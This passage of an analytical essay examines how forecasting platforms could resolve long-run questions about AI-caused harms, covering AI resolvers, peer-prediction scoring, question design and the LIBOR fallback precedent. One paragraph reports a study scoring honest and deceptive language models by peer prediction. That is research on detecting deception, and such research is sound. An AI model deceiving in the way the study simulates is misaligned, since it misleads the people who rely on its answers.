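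Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on harder cases, using 259 disputed Polymarket markets. They ran each model three times per market and took the majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final resolution in 89.6% of cases, and the worst model agreed in 71.4%. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* argues that enthusiasts for AI arbitration tend to skip the question of which AI to use. The gap of 18 percentage points between these two models suggests that the choice matters.

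Agreement with UMA is an imperfect measure of accuracy because UMA's voters can be wrong. The market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit resolved to No, although the BBC and other outlets had described one of his outfits as a suit. A model that answered Yes would be scored as wrong. If UMA was right in 90% of these disputes, DeepSeek's true accuracy could have been anywhere from about 80% to almost 100%, depending on whether it disagreed with the voters when they were right or when they were wrong. The researchers also relied on the prompt to restrict the models to information from before UMA's decision, so a model with web search could have come across a report of the result.

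Wen and colleagues also tried to predict disputes from the wording of the rules. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A question writer therefore can't count on AI to find ambiguity before it causes trouble. They think many disputes come from later events and conflicting reports, which no one could have found in the rules.

Chainlink, a company that supplies data to blockchains, describes a larger test in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*. Its system resolved 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, all from markets with more than $100,000 in trading, and was right on 89.3% of them. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, reports that the system was right on 99.7% of the sports questions but only 84.3% of the political ones. Popular markets tend to be about events that many journalists cover,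 so the evidence was probably easier to find than for an obscure question.

Kota's own experiment used 1,189 questions from Kalshi and treated the exchange's resolutions as correct. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, read the same search results for each question. Each was right 81% to 82% of the time. Combining their answers in a vote weighted by the models' confidence raised accuracy to 83.4%.

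The correlations between the models' errors were 0.53 to 0.69. By the formula for panels of human judges, three such models are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. If their errors had been independent, a simple majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time.

In another version, the models read one another's arguments before giving a final answer, and accuracy was about 76%. Kota concludes that confident models talked the others out of correct answers, but the detailed results don't support this. The models changed only 88 answers after reading the arguments, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, a net loss of two out of 3,567. Nearly all of the gap must therefore have existed before the discussion began, and different prompts or technical failures may explain it. The experiment is weak evidence against debate, but it also gives no reason to think that debate helps.

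The most useful result is that agreement helps to identify reliable answers:

| Three models' answers | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All the same, with high average confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| All the same, with lower average confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Split two to one | 211 | 57.8% |

A platform could let AI settle the first group, which is 47% of the questions, and send the rest to people. On these results it would get 12 of the 563 wrong.

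Accuracy also depended on the subject. The weighted vote was right on 92.9% of sports questions, 66.7% of the 21 economics questions and 58.0% of the 50 questions about companies. The last two figures are rough because the samples are small. But a question about AI and jobs has more in common with the economics and company questions than with the sports questions.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in all these tests. They would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary questions and should be better at interpreting awkward rules. But a better model still can't use results from a survey that nobody carried out, and these tests mostly concerned discrete events that somebody had recorded.

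### When missing evidence becomes a No

One of Kota's questions was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above a certain level between March 2025 and January 2026. It did, but the search returned ten articles from 2023 and 2024, all forecasts, so none contained the actual figures. All three models answered No because they had no evidence that the index had reached that level.

Another question was whether a new law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The articles implied cuts of about $825 billion but didn't mention that the bill had become law, and again every model answered No. Kota's set-up required a Yes or a No, so the models could report that the evidence was inadequate only by giving a lower confidence score.

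Bosse and colleagues did allow their system to void questions, but it rarely did. Of the 100 questions checked by hand, the expert thought three should have been voided, and the system had voided one of them. In all three, the named source didn't have the data, in one case because the US government shutdown had stopped its collection.

One out of three is a tiny sample, but the full set of questions also suggests that the system voids too few. The researchers estimated that between 1.1% and 8.4% of their 1,499 questions, or 16 to 126, needed voiding. The system voided five. In all five cases, the Gemini agents had disagreed and the Claude agent then chose to void the question. The Gemini agents alone would have voided none. Bosse and colleagues report that the Gemini agents tended to accept short extracts from Google's search results without checking whether the rules allowed that source.

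Missed voids matter more when the harm also destroys evidence. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 questions, the source failed in 150 cases where the harm had occurred and 35 where it hadn't. Suppose an AI resolver notices one in three of these failures and answers No when it misses one. It would record No on 100 questions where the harm had occurred and a careful person would have voided the question. The best-scoring forecast would fall from 18% to 16%, further below the true rate of 30%.

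That is a small change in the forecast, but forecasters who had correctly expected those 100 harms would get a bad score on each one instead of no score. Voided questions would also fall from 185 to about 62, so a platform that used voids as a warning of failing sources would think its sources had improved.

Having people review only the questions on which models disagree wouldn't solve this. Three models that read the same inadequate articles can easily agree, as they did about the S&P 500. Confidence scores may help if models become less confident when they have little evidence, but a model could also be confident for a bad reason, such as having read ten articles that all repeat one official figure.

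AI resolvers therefore need a way to decline. UMA's experimental AI resolver can answer "Too Early", according to Kota. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) argues that resolvers should be able to abstain and that developers should test them on fabricated and conflicting sources. But if a resolver correctly declines more often when the harm has occurred, informative missingness returns, and the best forecast in the example goes back to 18%. Declining is still better than a false No, especially if the resolver also records what evidence it couldn't find.

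### A fixed model and a changing web

Hall's proposal fixes the model and the prompt, but a model that searches the web also depends on a search system that someone else can change. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) gives a recent example. Reddit, one of the largest collections of public online discussion, received an average of 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers in the three weeks to 7 August 2026, but 0.52% between 14 and 17 August. OpenAI didn't explain the change.

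A similar fall in September 2025, from about 10% to 2%, roughly coincided with an obscure change to Google Search that limited how many results automated tools could collect. Some analysts thought this change had affected ChatGPT, while others thought OpenAI had deliberately reduced its use of Reddit, but people outside the company could not confirm either explanation.

Suppose a forecasting question is whether reports of people becoming dependent on chatbots will double by 2030. Many of these reports would appear first on forums. If an AI company dropped forums from its search results in 2029, an AI resolver using that search would find fewer reports even if the problem had grown. The resolver would still be running the same model with the same prompt, so checking them against the contract wouldn't reveal the change.

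Sources can also stop being updated. Klonick and DiResta report that Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, appeared not to have updated any article between 24 April and August 2026. Other AI systems kept using it, and one analysis estimated about 356,000 citations. A resolver checking whether an event happened in July could read an apparently complete article from April and conclude that it hadn't.

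A list of permitted sources would reduce this problem, provided the resolver opened them directly instead of relying on a search engine's ranking. Platforms should also save every page the resolver reads. Kota's experiment saved its search results, which made it possible to run different models on the same evidence. With a saved copy, someone who disputed a decision could check whether the model had misread the evidence or never received it.

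### Ten years with the same judge

Bosse and colleagues resolved all their questions within four months of writing them. A question about institutions in 2035 would need a judge that still worked after nearly a decade. Recording a model's version number on a blockchain doesn't preserve the model, so the contract would have no judge if the developer stopped running it. A platform could avoid this by choosing a model with public weights and keeping a copy, even if a private model was better.

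An old model might also struggle with new laws, agencies and technical terms. Dates are a particular problem. According to Kota, Chainlink's system made many of its mistakes by confusing the date an article was written with the date an event took place. A model whose training ended in 2026 could have more trouble with this in 2035, because everything it read about the question would be newer than its training data.

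The alternative is to resolve the question with a newer model. It would probably be more capable, but forecasters in 2026 couldn't inspect it. It would also have been trained on writing from the intervening years, which would reflect any decline the question is meant to measure.

Human judges may get used to a decline, but a model saved in 2026 would still have the standards it had then. A platform could give the old model and a new one the same documents and compare their verdicts. If the new model was consistently more lenient, standards might have slipped. The old model might also have misunderstood the documents, so people would need to read some of them.

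Hall is right that a model has no financial stake in a market, but its developer may have a great deal to lose from a finding that AI has damaged public knowledge. Even if the developer never interferes with a particular question, its ordinary decisions about how the model should discuss its own maker could affect how the model resolves it.

The same overlap can arise in routine questions. Bosse and colleagues started partly from revenue forecasts for every company in the S&P 500, including Google's owner, Alphabet. Gemini, a Google model, resolved most of the questions. Few of them can have concerned Alphabet, and nothing suggests that Gemini favoured it, but platforms could easily check for such bias. They could give a model the same evidence with the names of two AI companies swapped, or ask models from rival companies to resolve the same question. The second check would miss a bias that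 all AI developers share, such as a tendency to describe the effects of AI too favourably.

### Testing an AI resolver before the deadline

An advantage of AI resolvers over panels is that anyone with access to the model can test it before the outcome is known. The developers can freeze a version and run it thousands of times, with no memory carried over between runs. According to Kota, UMA's AI resolver costs about half a cent per question, whereas the expert in Bosse and colleagues' study needed an average of 13 minutes.

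Using a model as the resolver could make vague questions more usable. A question's author could ask whether a model would call some project a failure in 2030, based on the average of 20 runs. Forecasters could find out what the model would count as failure by giving it imaginary news reports from 2030, which they can't do with a panel whose members haven't been chosen yet. A platform could also run the model on questions that people had already resolved and investigate any human resolver who disagreed with it unusually often.

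Consistency is only part of reliability. In Wen and colleagues' test, the model Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 249 of the 259 markets, but its majority answer matched the final resolution in only 231. So in at least 18 markets, it gave the same answer all three times but UMA's voters chose a different one. Some of those voters may have been wrong, but running the model more times wouldn't have settled whether they were.

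Test cases for structural harms should include damaged evidence. One could be based on Argentina after 2007, with the country, dates and figures changed so that the model can't recognise it. A good resolver should not rely on the official inflation rate alone. A resolver that treated all government statistics as unreliable would also pass, so another case should resemble the Bureau of Labor Statistics after the firing of its commissioner, where the resolver should continue to use the bureau's data. A third case could include a survey that stopped without announcement, to test whether the resolver detects this.

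These tests would catch only the kinds of failure that somebody had thought to include, so people would still need to check real decisions. *The Market Is the Reward* suggests that AI agents could collect and organise evidence while people decide disputed interpretations. People should also check a random sample of undisputed decisions, because a confident No based on missing evidence would be among those. Checking 100 questions at 13 minutes each takes about 22 hours. That was enough for Bosse and colleagues to find two missed voids. But a question about a slow, society-wide harm could take an expert weeks, and the expert might lack the evidence too.

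## Scoring forecasts without an outside answer

An expert who checks an AI resolver's verdict may have no better evidence than the AI had. A platform that expects this can score its forecasters against one another now instead of waiting for an answer. Economists call such methods peer prediction. They use only the forecasts as data, so they can't lose their data source, but they have to make an honest answer score higher than one that merely matches everyone else's.

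### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 172 questions about threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two groups of participants, experts on those threats and superforecasters. Bridget Williams, writing with the Institute, counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters.

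Some of the questions ran to 2050 or 2100, too late for a score to motivate anyone in 2022, and nobody could score a forecast of extinction if it came true. For such questions, *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes measuring how well people predict other forecasters' judgments instead. The tournament did this for its long-run questions with a method called reciprocal scoring. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups, and each person earns more the closer they come to the other group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* that if you expect the other group to research the question carefully and answer it well, your best guess at their answer is your own careful answer.

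Someone paid to match a group's median forecast should report that median, whatever they believe themselves, so their best answer depends a great deal on the group. In the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Four months of discussion had done little to change either group's views.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. This may be because careful forecasters worry less. Another possible explanation is that more than half of the participants were superforecasters. People often assume that others think as they do, so participants with a typical superforecaster's opinion may have had an advantage regardless of skill.

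By 2025 the outcomes of 38 short-run questions were known, which gives some idea of how good a target these groups' forecasts were. AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Someone who had forecast 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25, and someone who had forecast 2.3% would get 0.95. If they were scored instead by squared distance from the superforecasters' median, the first would get 0.23 and the second a perfect 0.

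One surprise doesn't prove that 2.3% was a careless forecast, but across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. Both groups erred in the same direction, so having each predict the other wouldn't have removed the error. The median is still a sensible target, because on the resolved questions it was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on those questions and opinions about long-run risk, so a good track record gave little help in choosing between 0.38% and 3%.

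### An experiment with known answers

Karger and colleagues had tested reciprocal scoring a year earlier on questions whose answers they could check. In early June 2021 they asked people recruited through Prolific to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including oil prices, Covid-19 cases in India and the temperature in New York. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained in three randomly assigned groups. In one group, the five people closest to the real outcomes won $100 each. In another, the prizes went to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The control group knew that a lottery would decide its prizes.

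The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors. More negative numbers are better.

| Group | People | Error of best estimates | Error of whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

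On best estimates, the two scored groups did almost equally well, and both beat the control group. When the researchers included the whole range each person thought possible, the group scored on outcomes did significantly better than the group scored reciprocally, whose gain over the control group was about two-thirds as large.

This is encouraging, but the superforecasters were competing for a prize based on the real outcomes, so the people trying to match them were matching a panel that was trying to be right. The experiment didn't test what happens when nobody can ever check whether a harm occurred and the panels can only try to match each other.

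Karger and colleagues show how forecasters can settle on a lazy answer. In their example, three forecasters are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers could last, because no forecaster would gain by departing from the others. The lazy answers would not last if everyone knew that at least one person would always do the modelling, and if the modelling led everyone to the same number. The second condition is hard to believe for AI risk, given how far apart the tournament's two groups remained.

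Forecasters may also care about being right, which limits the damage. In the researchers' model, a forecaster does best by reporting a weighted average of what they believe and what they expect the others to say. Someone who believes 30%, expects the others to say 10%, and cares equally about the truth and the prize would report 20%.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Reciprocal scoring penalises a minority even when it is right. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, can reward one. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everybody else will answer it. The organiser then scores each answer:

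Information score = ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

Suppose 30% of people say that a harm has occurred, and the average prediction of that share was 15%. A "yes" answer scores ln(30/15), or about 0.69, and a "no" answer scores ln(70/85), or about −0.19. (Prelec uses a geometric mean for the average.) A second score rewards accurate predictions. If the two scores have equal weight, somebody who predicted 30% gets the maximum second score of zero, and somebody who predicted 15% gets about −0.07.

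Honest answers have higher expected scores because people's own experiences affect how they expect others to answer. Suppose everyone starts out thinking the harm is equally likely to be mild or severe, and that 10% of people would notice a mild harm and 50% a severe one. Someone who has noticed the harm thinks it is five times as likely to be severe as mild, and expects about 43% of people to report it. Someone who hasn't noticed it expects only 24%. Those who noticed it therefore think the others are underestimating how common Yes answers are. They expect an average information score of 0.20 for an honest Yes and −0.19 for a false No. People who didn't notice the harm also do better by telling the truth, with expected scores of 0.03 for No and −0.45 for Yes.

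This only works if people start from the same beliefs, as in the example, and expect one another to be honest. The group also has to be large enough that one answer hardly changes the shares. Even so, Karger and colleagues cite a study in which the method made people more honest in online surveys.

An honest answer can still be wrong. If a chatbot wrongly convinced 30% of people that the harm had occurred, and most people did not know how many others it had convinced, "Yes" would earn the same 0.69. If a real decline were so gradual that only 2% of people noticed it, and the average prediction was 5%, their correct answer would earn ln(2/5), or about −0.92.

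### A market that pays by its last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that never needs an outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each has some private evidence, sees every earlier forecast and reports a probability. After each report, the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few people get a flat fee, and everyone before them is paid by how much they improved on the previous forecast, using the last report as a stand-in for the truth:

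Payment = *r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the previous forecast, *q* is the forecaster's own, and *r* is the final one. Someone who moves the market from 20% to 30% earns about 0.08 if it ends at 40% and loses about 0.03 if it ends back at 20%.

The flat fee is meant to discourage exaggeration. Payments tend to be higher when the last forecaster is very certain, so a forecaster might overstate their evidence to make later forecasters more confident. This matters less as more people with their own evidence follow, and the flat fee ensures that nobody's pay depends on someone who came soon after them.

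The market needs more later forecasters when their evidence is worse. By the paper's formula, if each person has a clue that points to the right answer 90% of the time, 11 later forecasters are enough to keep the gap between what someone believes and what they expect the last person to say below one percentage point. The number rises to 45 if the clues are right 70% of the time, and to 149 if they are right 60% of the time. A harm that made everyone's evidence worse would therefore make the market longer and more expensive just when a platform needed it.

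The proof that forecasters do best by being honest assumes that they are rational, don't mind risk and start from the same beliefs. It also assumes that different evidence leads to different forecasts, and that everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative but never conclusive. The pieces of evidence must also be independent given the true answer, so that two people are no more likely to be misled together than chance would suggest. Srinivasan and colleagues point out, fairly, that ordinary prediction markets need nearly the same assumptions to guarantee honesty. But in an ordinary market, the outcome eventually becomes known and exposes a shared mistake.

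The design doesn't reward one kind of collusion, in which everyone repeats the same number, because nobody improves on the previous forecast. But it had not been tested experimentally when it was published, and the paper describing it reports mixed results from tests of related methods.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, calls "market" a misnomer for self-resolving markets, because the forecasters are taking turns at peer prediction. It also describes an ordinary market in which traders bet on whether scientific findings would hold up in repeat studies. The repeat studies took much longer than expected, so the organisers paid the traders according to the final prices, which turned out to be right in 75% of cases. The review doesn't count this as evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected real results to decide their pay.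 If they had known that only the final price mattered, they could have traded on each other's enthusiasm, as in a bubble.

### When everyone asks the same AI

Independence is the assumption that AI is most likely to break. Suppose everyone in a self-resolving market consults the same AI model, which wrongly puts the chance of a harm at 5%. One forecaster has interviewed people affected by the harm and raises the market's estimate from 5% to 40%. The next forecaster consults the model and moves the estimate back to 5%, where it stays. The forecaster who did the interviews loses about 0.33, and the one who copied the model gains as much. This can happen without anyone cheating, because the later forecasters may sincerely believe the model.

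Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness. Karger and colleagues worried that a forecaster who found an important article in a language few others read would be tempted to ignore it, since the other team probably hadn't seen it. Their remedy was large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if all 50 search with the same AI system, and it has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 90%. The forecaster would then be right to expect that using the article wouldn't improve their score.

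*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial solution for scoring people who label data online. An existing method rewards two workers for agreeing about the same item more often than they would agree about two different items. That stops workers from giving the same answer to everything, but two workers who copy an AI will still score well. In the paper's version, the organiser also asks an AI to label the items, and compares the workers' answers only across items that the AI labelled the same way.

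If two workers each flag as toxic 10% of the online comments that the AI labelled harmless, their labels would match about 82% of the time by chance when they read different comments. If their labels match 94% of the time when they read the same comment, they score 0.12, the difference between the two rates. Two workers who copy the AI's labels always agree, whether they read the same comment or different ones, so they score zero. In effect, the method rewards what people know beyond what the AI told the organiser.

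Zhang and colleagues tested this on labels for 3,459 social media comments and on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, with simulated cheats added. When the cheats used GPT-4, the new method scored a randomly chosen real worker above a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time on the chatbot comparisons, compared with 70% for the older method. On the social media labels, the improvement was only one or two percentage points. The conditions the method needs held consistently when the organiser used the same model as the cheats, but not always when the models differed. The theory also doesn't protect against someone who does the work and then mixes their own answer with the AI's, which is roughly how a conscientious forecaster might use an AI adviser.

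A forecasting platform would have two more problems. The method needs many similar items, but a question about whether a country's institutions have weakened may be unique. It also assumes that people's own judgments are linked to the AI's only through the truth. Someone who has got their news from an AI system for five years could answer without consulting it and still repeat its mistakes. If their colleagues had learned from the same system and the organiser had asked a different one, the method could even pay them for agreeing on those mistakes.

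Language models can also be the forecasters. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used peer prediction to score groups of four models, some honest and some deceptive. The honest models generally scored higher, even when a much smaller model helped do the scoring, but the results became inconsistent when three of the four were deceptive. The findings are reassuring about a single deceptive model, but four honest models could all have learned the same false claim, leaving none with the right answer.

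### What agreement can establish

Peer scoring seems to make people work harder. In the 2021 experiment, the median person under reciprocal scoring spent 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 in the control group and 41 in the group scored on outcomes.

Reciprocal scoring can also show whether separate groups reach similar conclusions. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used it with two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters, who estimated how 13 policies would affect Covid-19 deaths in the United States. The teams couldn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. This suggests that the answers weren't random or peculiar to one team, though the teams may have agreed partly because both could read the same epidemiological models.

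The evidence on honesty is weaker. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They put the average difference at 15%. A platform that uses peer scores should therefore ask forecasters for two numbers, what they believe and what they expect the others to say, and pay only for the second. Forecasters would have no financial incentive to report their beliefs accurately, but the platform would have less reason to confuse those beliefs with predictions of what others will say.

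The forecasts of total deaths were still inaccurate. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, but the count had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring didn't necessarily cause these errors, because other projections at the time were similar for 2020 and the pandemic was hard to predict. But it didn't reveal the errors, which the researchers discovered because hospitals and officials kept counting deaths.

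They had less evidence to check the policy rankings against. Later research supported the forecasters' view that banning only large gatherings did relatively little, but several studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the most effective single policy. The orders in those studies were often looser than the one in the tournament, so the comparison doesn't show who was right.

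Srinivasan and colleagues mention that putting trusted forecasters at the end of a self-resolving market could connect it to better information. If the last ten forecasters had seen unpublished court records or carried out their own survey, earlier forecasters would have a reason to predict what that evidence would show. However, the last ten would in effect be judges, and the platform would have to keep them and their evidence independent of the AI systems that everyone else was using.

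## Writing a question meant to survive the harm it tracks

No scoring rule can recover evidence that nobody collected, so an author who expects a harm to damage its own record has to arrange for the evidence to be collected before the forecast opens. A good question to practise on is "Will US adults' ability to tell true news reports from false ones fall by at least 10 percentage points between 2026 and 2030 because of AI?" With one survey that fails 50% of the time if the harm occurs and 5% of the time if it doesn't, a forecaster who believes the harm has a 30% chance of occurring scores best by reporting 18%.

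An author could rewrite the question one clause at a time, though every clause has a drawback. The surveys, thresholds and failure rates used here are invented.

### Separating the fall from its cause

The words "because of AI" should go first. If they stayed, a dispute about causes could void a question whose survey had worked perfectly. The measured fall gets a question of its own:

> Question 1: Will US adults' average score on Survey A's news test be at least 10 percentage points lower in October 2030 than in December 2026?

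Survey A tests 2,000 adults from a panel that recruits by postal address and works mostly online. A person's score is the share of 20 headlines they correctly mark as true or false.

AI's part in any fall needs an experiment:

> Question 2: In August 2030, Survey A will divide 4,000 other panel members at random into two equal groups and pay one group to avoid AI chatbots and AI news summaries for eight weeks. Will the paid group then score at least 3 percentage points higher than the other group on the news test?

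A Yes would be good evidence that people's own use of AI was lowering their scores in 2030, but a No would be much harder to interpret. Both groups would still see AI-written fakes in their feeds, and eight weeks might not restore a skill that had faded over four years. Some people would also cheat. More than a fifth of the ICML reviewers under a ban on AI admitted using it. If a fifth of the people told not to use AI ignored the ban completely, a true difference of 3 points would shrink to 2.4 and the question would resolve No.

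The author therefore has to give up measuring AI's total effect, but this lets Question 1 resolve even if nobody ever agrees on the cause.

### Freezing the test

The next clause fixes what the survey measures:

> The 2026 test uses 200 headlines from 2022, and the 2030 test uses 200 from 2026. Half the headlines in each set are true. Each participant sees 20 randomly chosen headlines with their dates. Before this question opens, fact-checkers will settle which headlines are true, and the organisers will place both sets, the 2026 answers and the scoring code in two public archives. The headlines for the 2030 test will stay encrypted until that test is over.

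Both tests use four-year-old headlines, so the age of the headlines doesn't make the second test harder. Using headlines this old also means that people in 2030 don't have to agree on what is true, which matters if fact-checkers have lost their funding or authority by then.

The question uses many headlines because some are much harder than others. Suppose the share of people who get a headline right typically varies by 15 percentage points from one headline to the next. Two sets of 20 headlines could then differ in average difficulty by about nine points by chance, nearly as much as the fall specified in the question. With 200 in each set, the margin is about three points. If people's scores vary by a similar amount, testing 2,000 people each time adds a margin of only about one point. A pollster with extra money should therefore spend it on checking more headlines before recruiting more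 people.

The two archives should be in different countries and run by different organizations. Zenodo, run by the physics laboratory CERN in Switzerland, and the Internet Archive in San Francisco would be suitable. Encryption keeps the headlines out of AI training data and stops participants from looking them up, but somebody has to keep the key for four years. Two institutions should each hold a copy of the key, although every extra copy makes a leak more likely.

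Saving the scoring code prevents a new method of weighting or screening from creating a false trend. But screening rules written in 2026 may miss the AI agents of 2030. If the archive also holds details such as response times and records of pasted text, the pollster can apply new screening to both years' answers and compare the results. However, the more of these details the archive holds, the easier it is to identify respondents.

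### Two surveys instead of one

A second survey protects the question best if it would fail for different reasons:

> If Survey A fails, this question resolves based on the change in Survey B's average score over the same period. Survey B tests 500 adults in person and on paper, with its own headlines and fact-checkers.

Survey B has to run in 2026 as well, so that the resolver never compares an online score with an in-person one. With 500 people each time, the margin of error from sampling is about two points, or somewhat more if interviewers visit only a few towns. That is small enough to detect a 10-point fall. But someone has to pay for two rounds of interviews that the resolver may never use.

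| What goes wrong | Survey A (online) | Survey B (in person) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants let AI agents answer | At risk | Protected |
| A pandemic stops home visits | Protected | At risk |
| Survey A's funder withdraws | At risk | Protected, if it has another funder |
| Survey A's fact-checkers make mistakes | At risk | Protected |
| People stop answering surveys of any kind | At risk | At risk |
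| A government punishes pollsters | At risk | At risk |

The last two rows are the most worrying for a question about public knowledge, because the harm itself could cause them.

With two surveys, the platform scores the question unless both fail. If each fails as often as the single survey did, and the failures are independent, both fail 25% of the time under the harm and 0.25% of the time without it. So:

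Best-scoring forecast = (0.3 × 0.75) / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.9975) ≈ 24%

If the surveys usually fail together, the second one adds much less:

| Surveys | All fail if harm occurs | All fail if it doesn't | Voided out of 1,000 | Best-scoring forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 5% | 185 | 18% |
| Two, usually failing together | 45% | 4% | 163 | 20% |
| Two, independent | 25% | 0.25% | 77 | 24% |
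| Three, independent | 12.5% | 0.01% | 38 | 27% |

In the second row, when the harm makes one survey fail, the other fails too in nine cases out of ten. Two online polls from the same company might well fail together this often. The author can't know the real rates in advance, but can at least count how many causes in a list like the one above would stop both surveys.

These figures assume that every published survey result is correct. Under the error rates from the earlier example, the best-scoring forecast is 14.5% with one survey and 18.6% with two independent ones. If the resolver consults a backup only when the first survey is missing, the backup can't correct a wrong number published by the first. The Treasury's rule for a missing price index had the same gap.

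### How contracts left LIBOR

Banks and their customers closed this gap for LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate. LIBOR was a set of interest rates that determined payments on loans and derivatives around the world, and its administrator calculated it from figures submitted by panels of large banks. As banks prepared to leave the panels, LIBOR could have continued to be published every morning without reflecting what banks paid to borrow.

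The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which writes standard terms for derivatives, asked market participants in 2019 what contracts should do in that case. Most respondents didn't want future contracts to keep using a rate that a regulator had declared unrepresentative, but they disagreed about how to arrange this. ISDA asked again in 2020, with a yes-or-no question. The Brattle Group's *Summary of Responses to the ISDA 2020 Consultation* (2020) reports that 126 of 138 market participants wanted contracts to switch when LIBOR ended or when the regulator declared it unrepresentative, whichever came first. Ten of the 12 who answered no were banks or broker-dealers. Some opponents worried that a derivative might switch on a different date from the loan it was meant to hedge.

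The regulator was the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Arthur Cox's *Benchmark reform ISDA launches IBOR fallbacks supplement* explains that the FCA had to declare that the rate was unrepresentative, or would be from a given date, and would not become representative again. The FCA also had to be aware that its declaration would activate the fallbacks in contracts. This second condition meant that an official who criticised LIBOR in a speech couldn't accidentally switch thousands of contracts to their fallback rates.

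The new terms applied to new contracts from 25 January 2021. Companies could adopt them for existing contracts by signing up to the ISDA (2020) protocol, instead of renegotiating each contract. More than 13,500 had signed up by March 2021, according to Mayer Brown's *FCA Announcement Helps LIBOR Transition for Derivatives to Pick Up Speed*.

On 5 March 2021, the FCA (2021) announced that 26 of the 35 LIBOR rates would stop and the other nine would become unrepresentative, those in sterling and yen after the end of 2021 and those in US dollars after June 2023. Clifford Chance's *UK FCA announcement on cessation and loss of representativeness* (2021) adds that the announcement fixed the adjustment between LIBOR and the rates that would replace it. Companies therefore knew the adjustment months before they needed it, and nothing that happened to LIBOR afterwards could change it.

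The FCA proposed to require the administrator to keep publishing the sterling and yen rates for a while in "synthetic" form, and to consider the same for dollars. A synthetic rate was the replacement rate plus the fixed adjustment, with no submissions from banks. The FCA considered this a fair approximation for old contracts that would be hard to convert, but said it would not be representative and that UK-regulated firms would not be allowed to use it in new contracts. A contract whose fallback applied only if the rate was missing could have kept using LIBOR even though banks no longer submitted rates for it, while contracts with ISDA's trigger moved to the replacement rate.

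An unrepresentative source can also last longer than expected. HSF Kramer's *ISDA to re-consult on pre-cessation fallbacks* (2020) reported that in early 2020 the FCA expected an unrepresentative LIBOR to appear for only "months, not years". A year later the FCA proposed a full year for the yen rates alone.

LIBOR is an encouraging precedent, but the FCA had an easier job than someone trying to detect manipulation like INDEC's. It didn't have to uncover a secret, because most of the banks on each panel had already given notice that they would leave. It also supervised LIBOR's administrator and had legal powers, whereas no regulator supervises surveys of news judgment.

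### A trigger for a survey

Without a regulator, the author has to appoint somebody:

> A survey fails if it has no published result by 31 March 2031. It also fails if two of the three named auditors declare, before seeing any scores, that its result is not comparable with 2026 and that they know their declaration will disqualify it.

The auditors should be statisticians from different institutions, with at least one outside the United States. The organisers would show them response rates, changes in method and the results of tests for AI agents. The auditors would also learn the size of any gap between the falls the two surveys measured, but not which survey showed the larger fall. With the sample sizes above, a gap of more than five points would rarely arise by chance. Keeping the scores secret stops auditors from disqualifying a survey because they dislike its result, though they might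 guess it.

The clause also needs to name successors. *Pre-cessation trigger consultation* (2020), a blog post responding to ISDA, asked what would happen if a different government body declared LIBOR unrepresentative or the FCA changed its name. Auditors retire, so each should have a named replacement.

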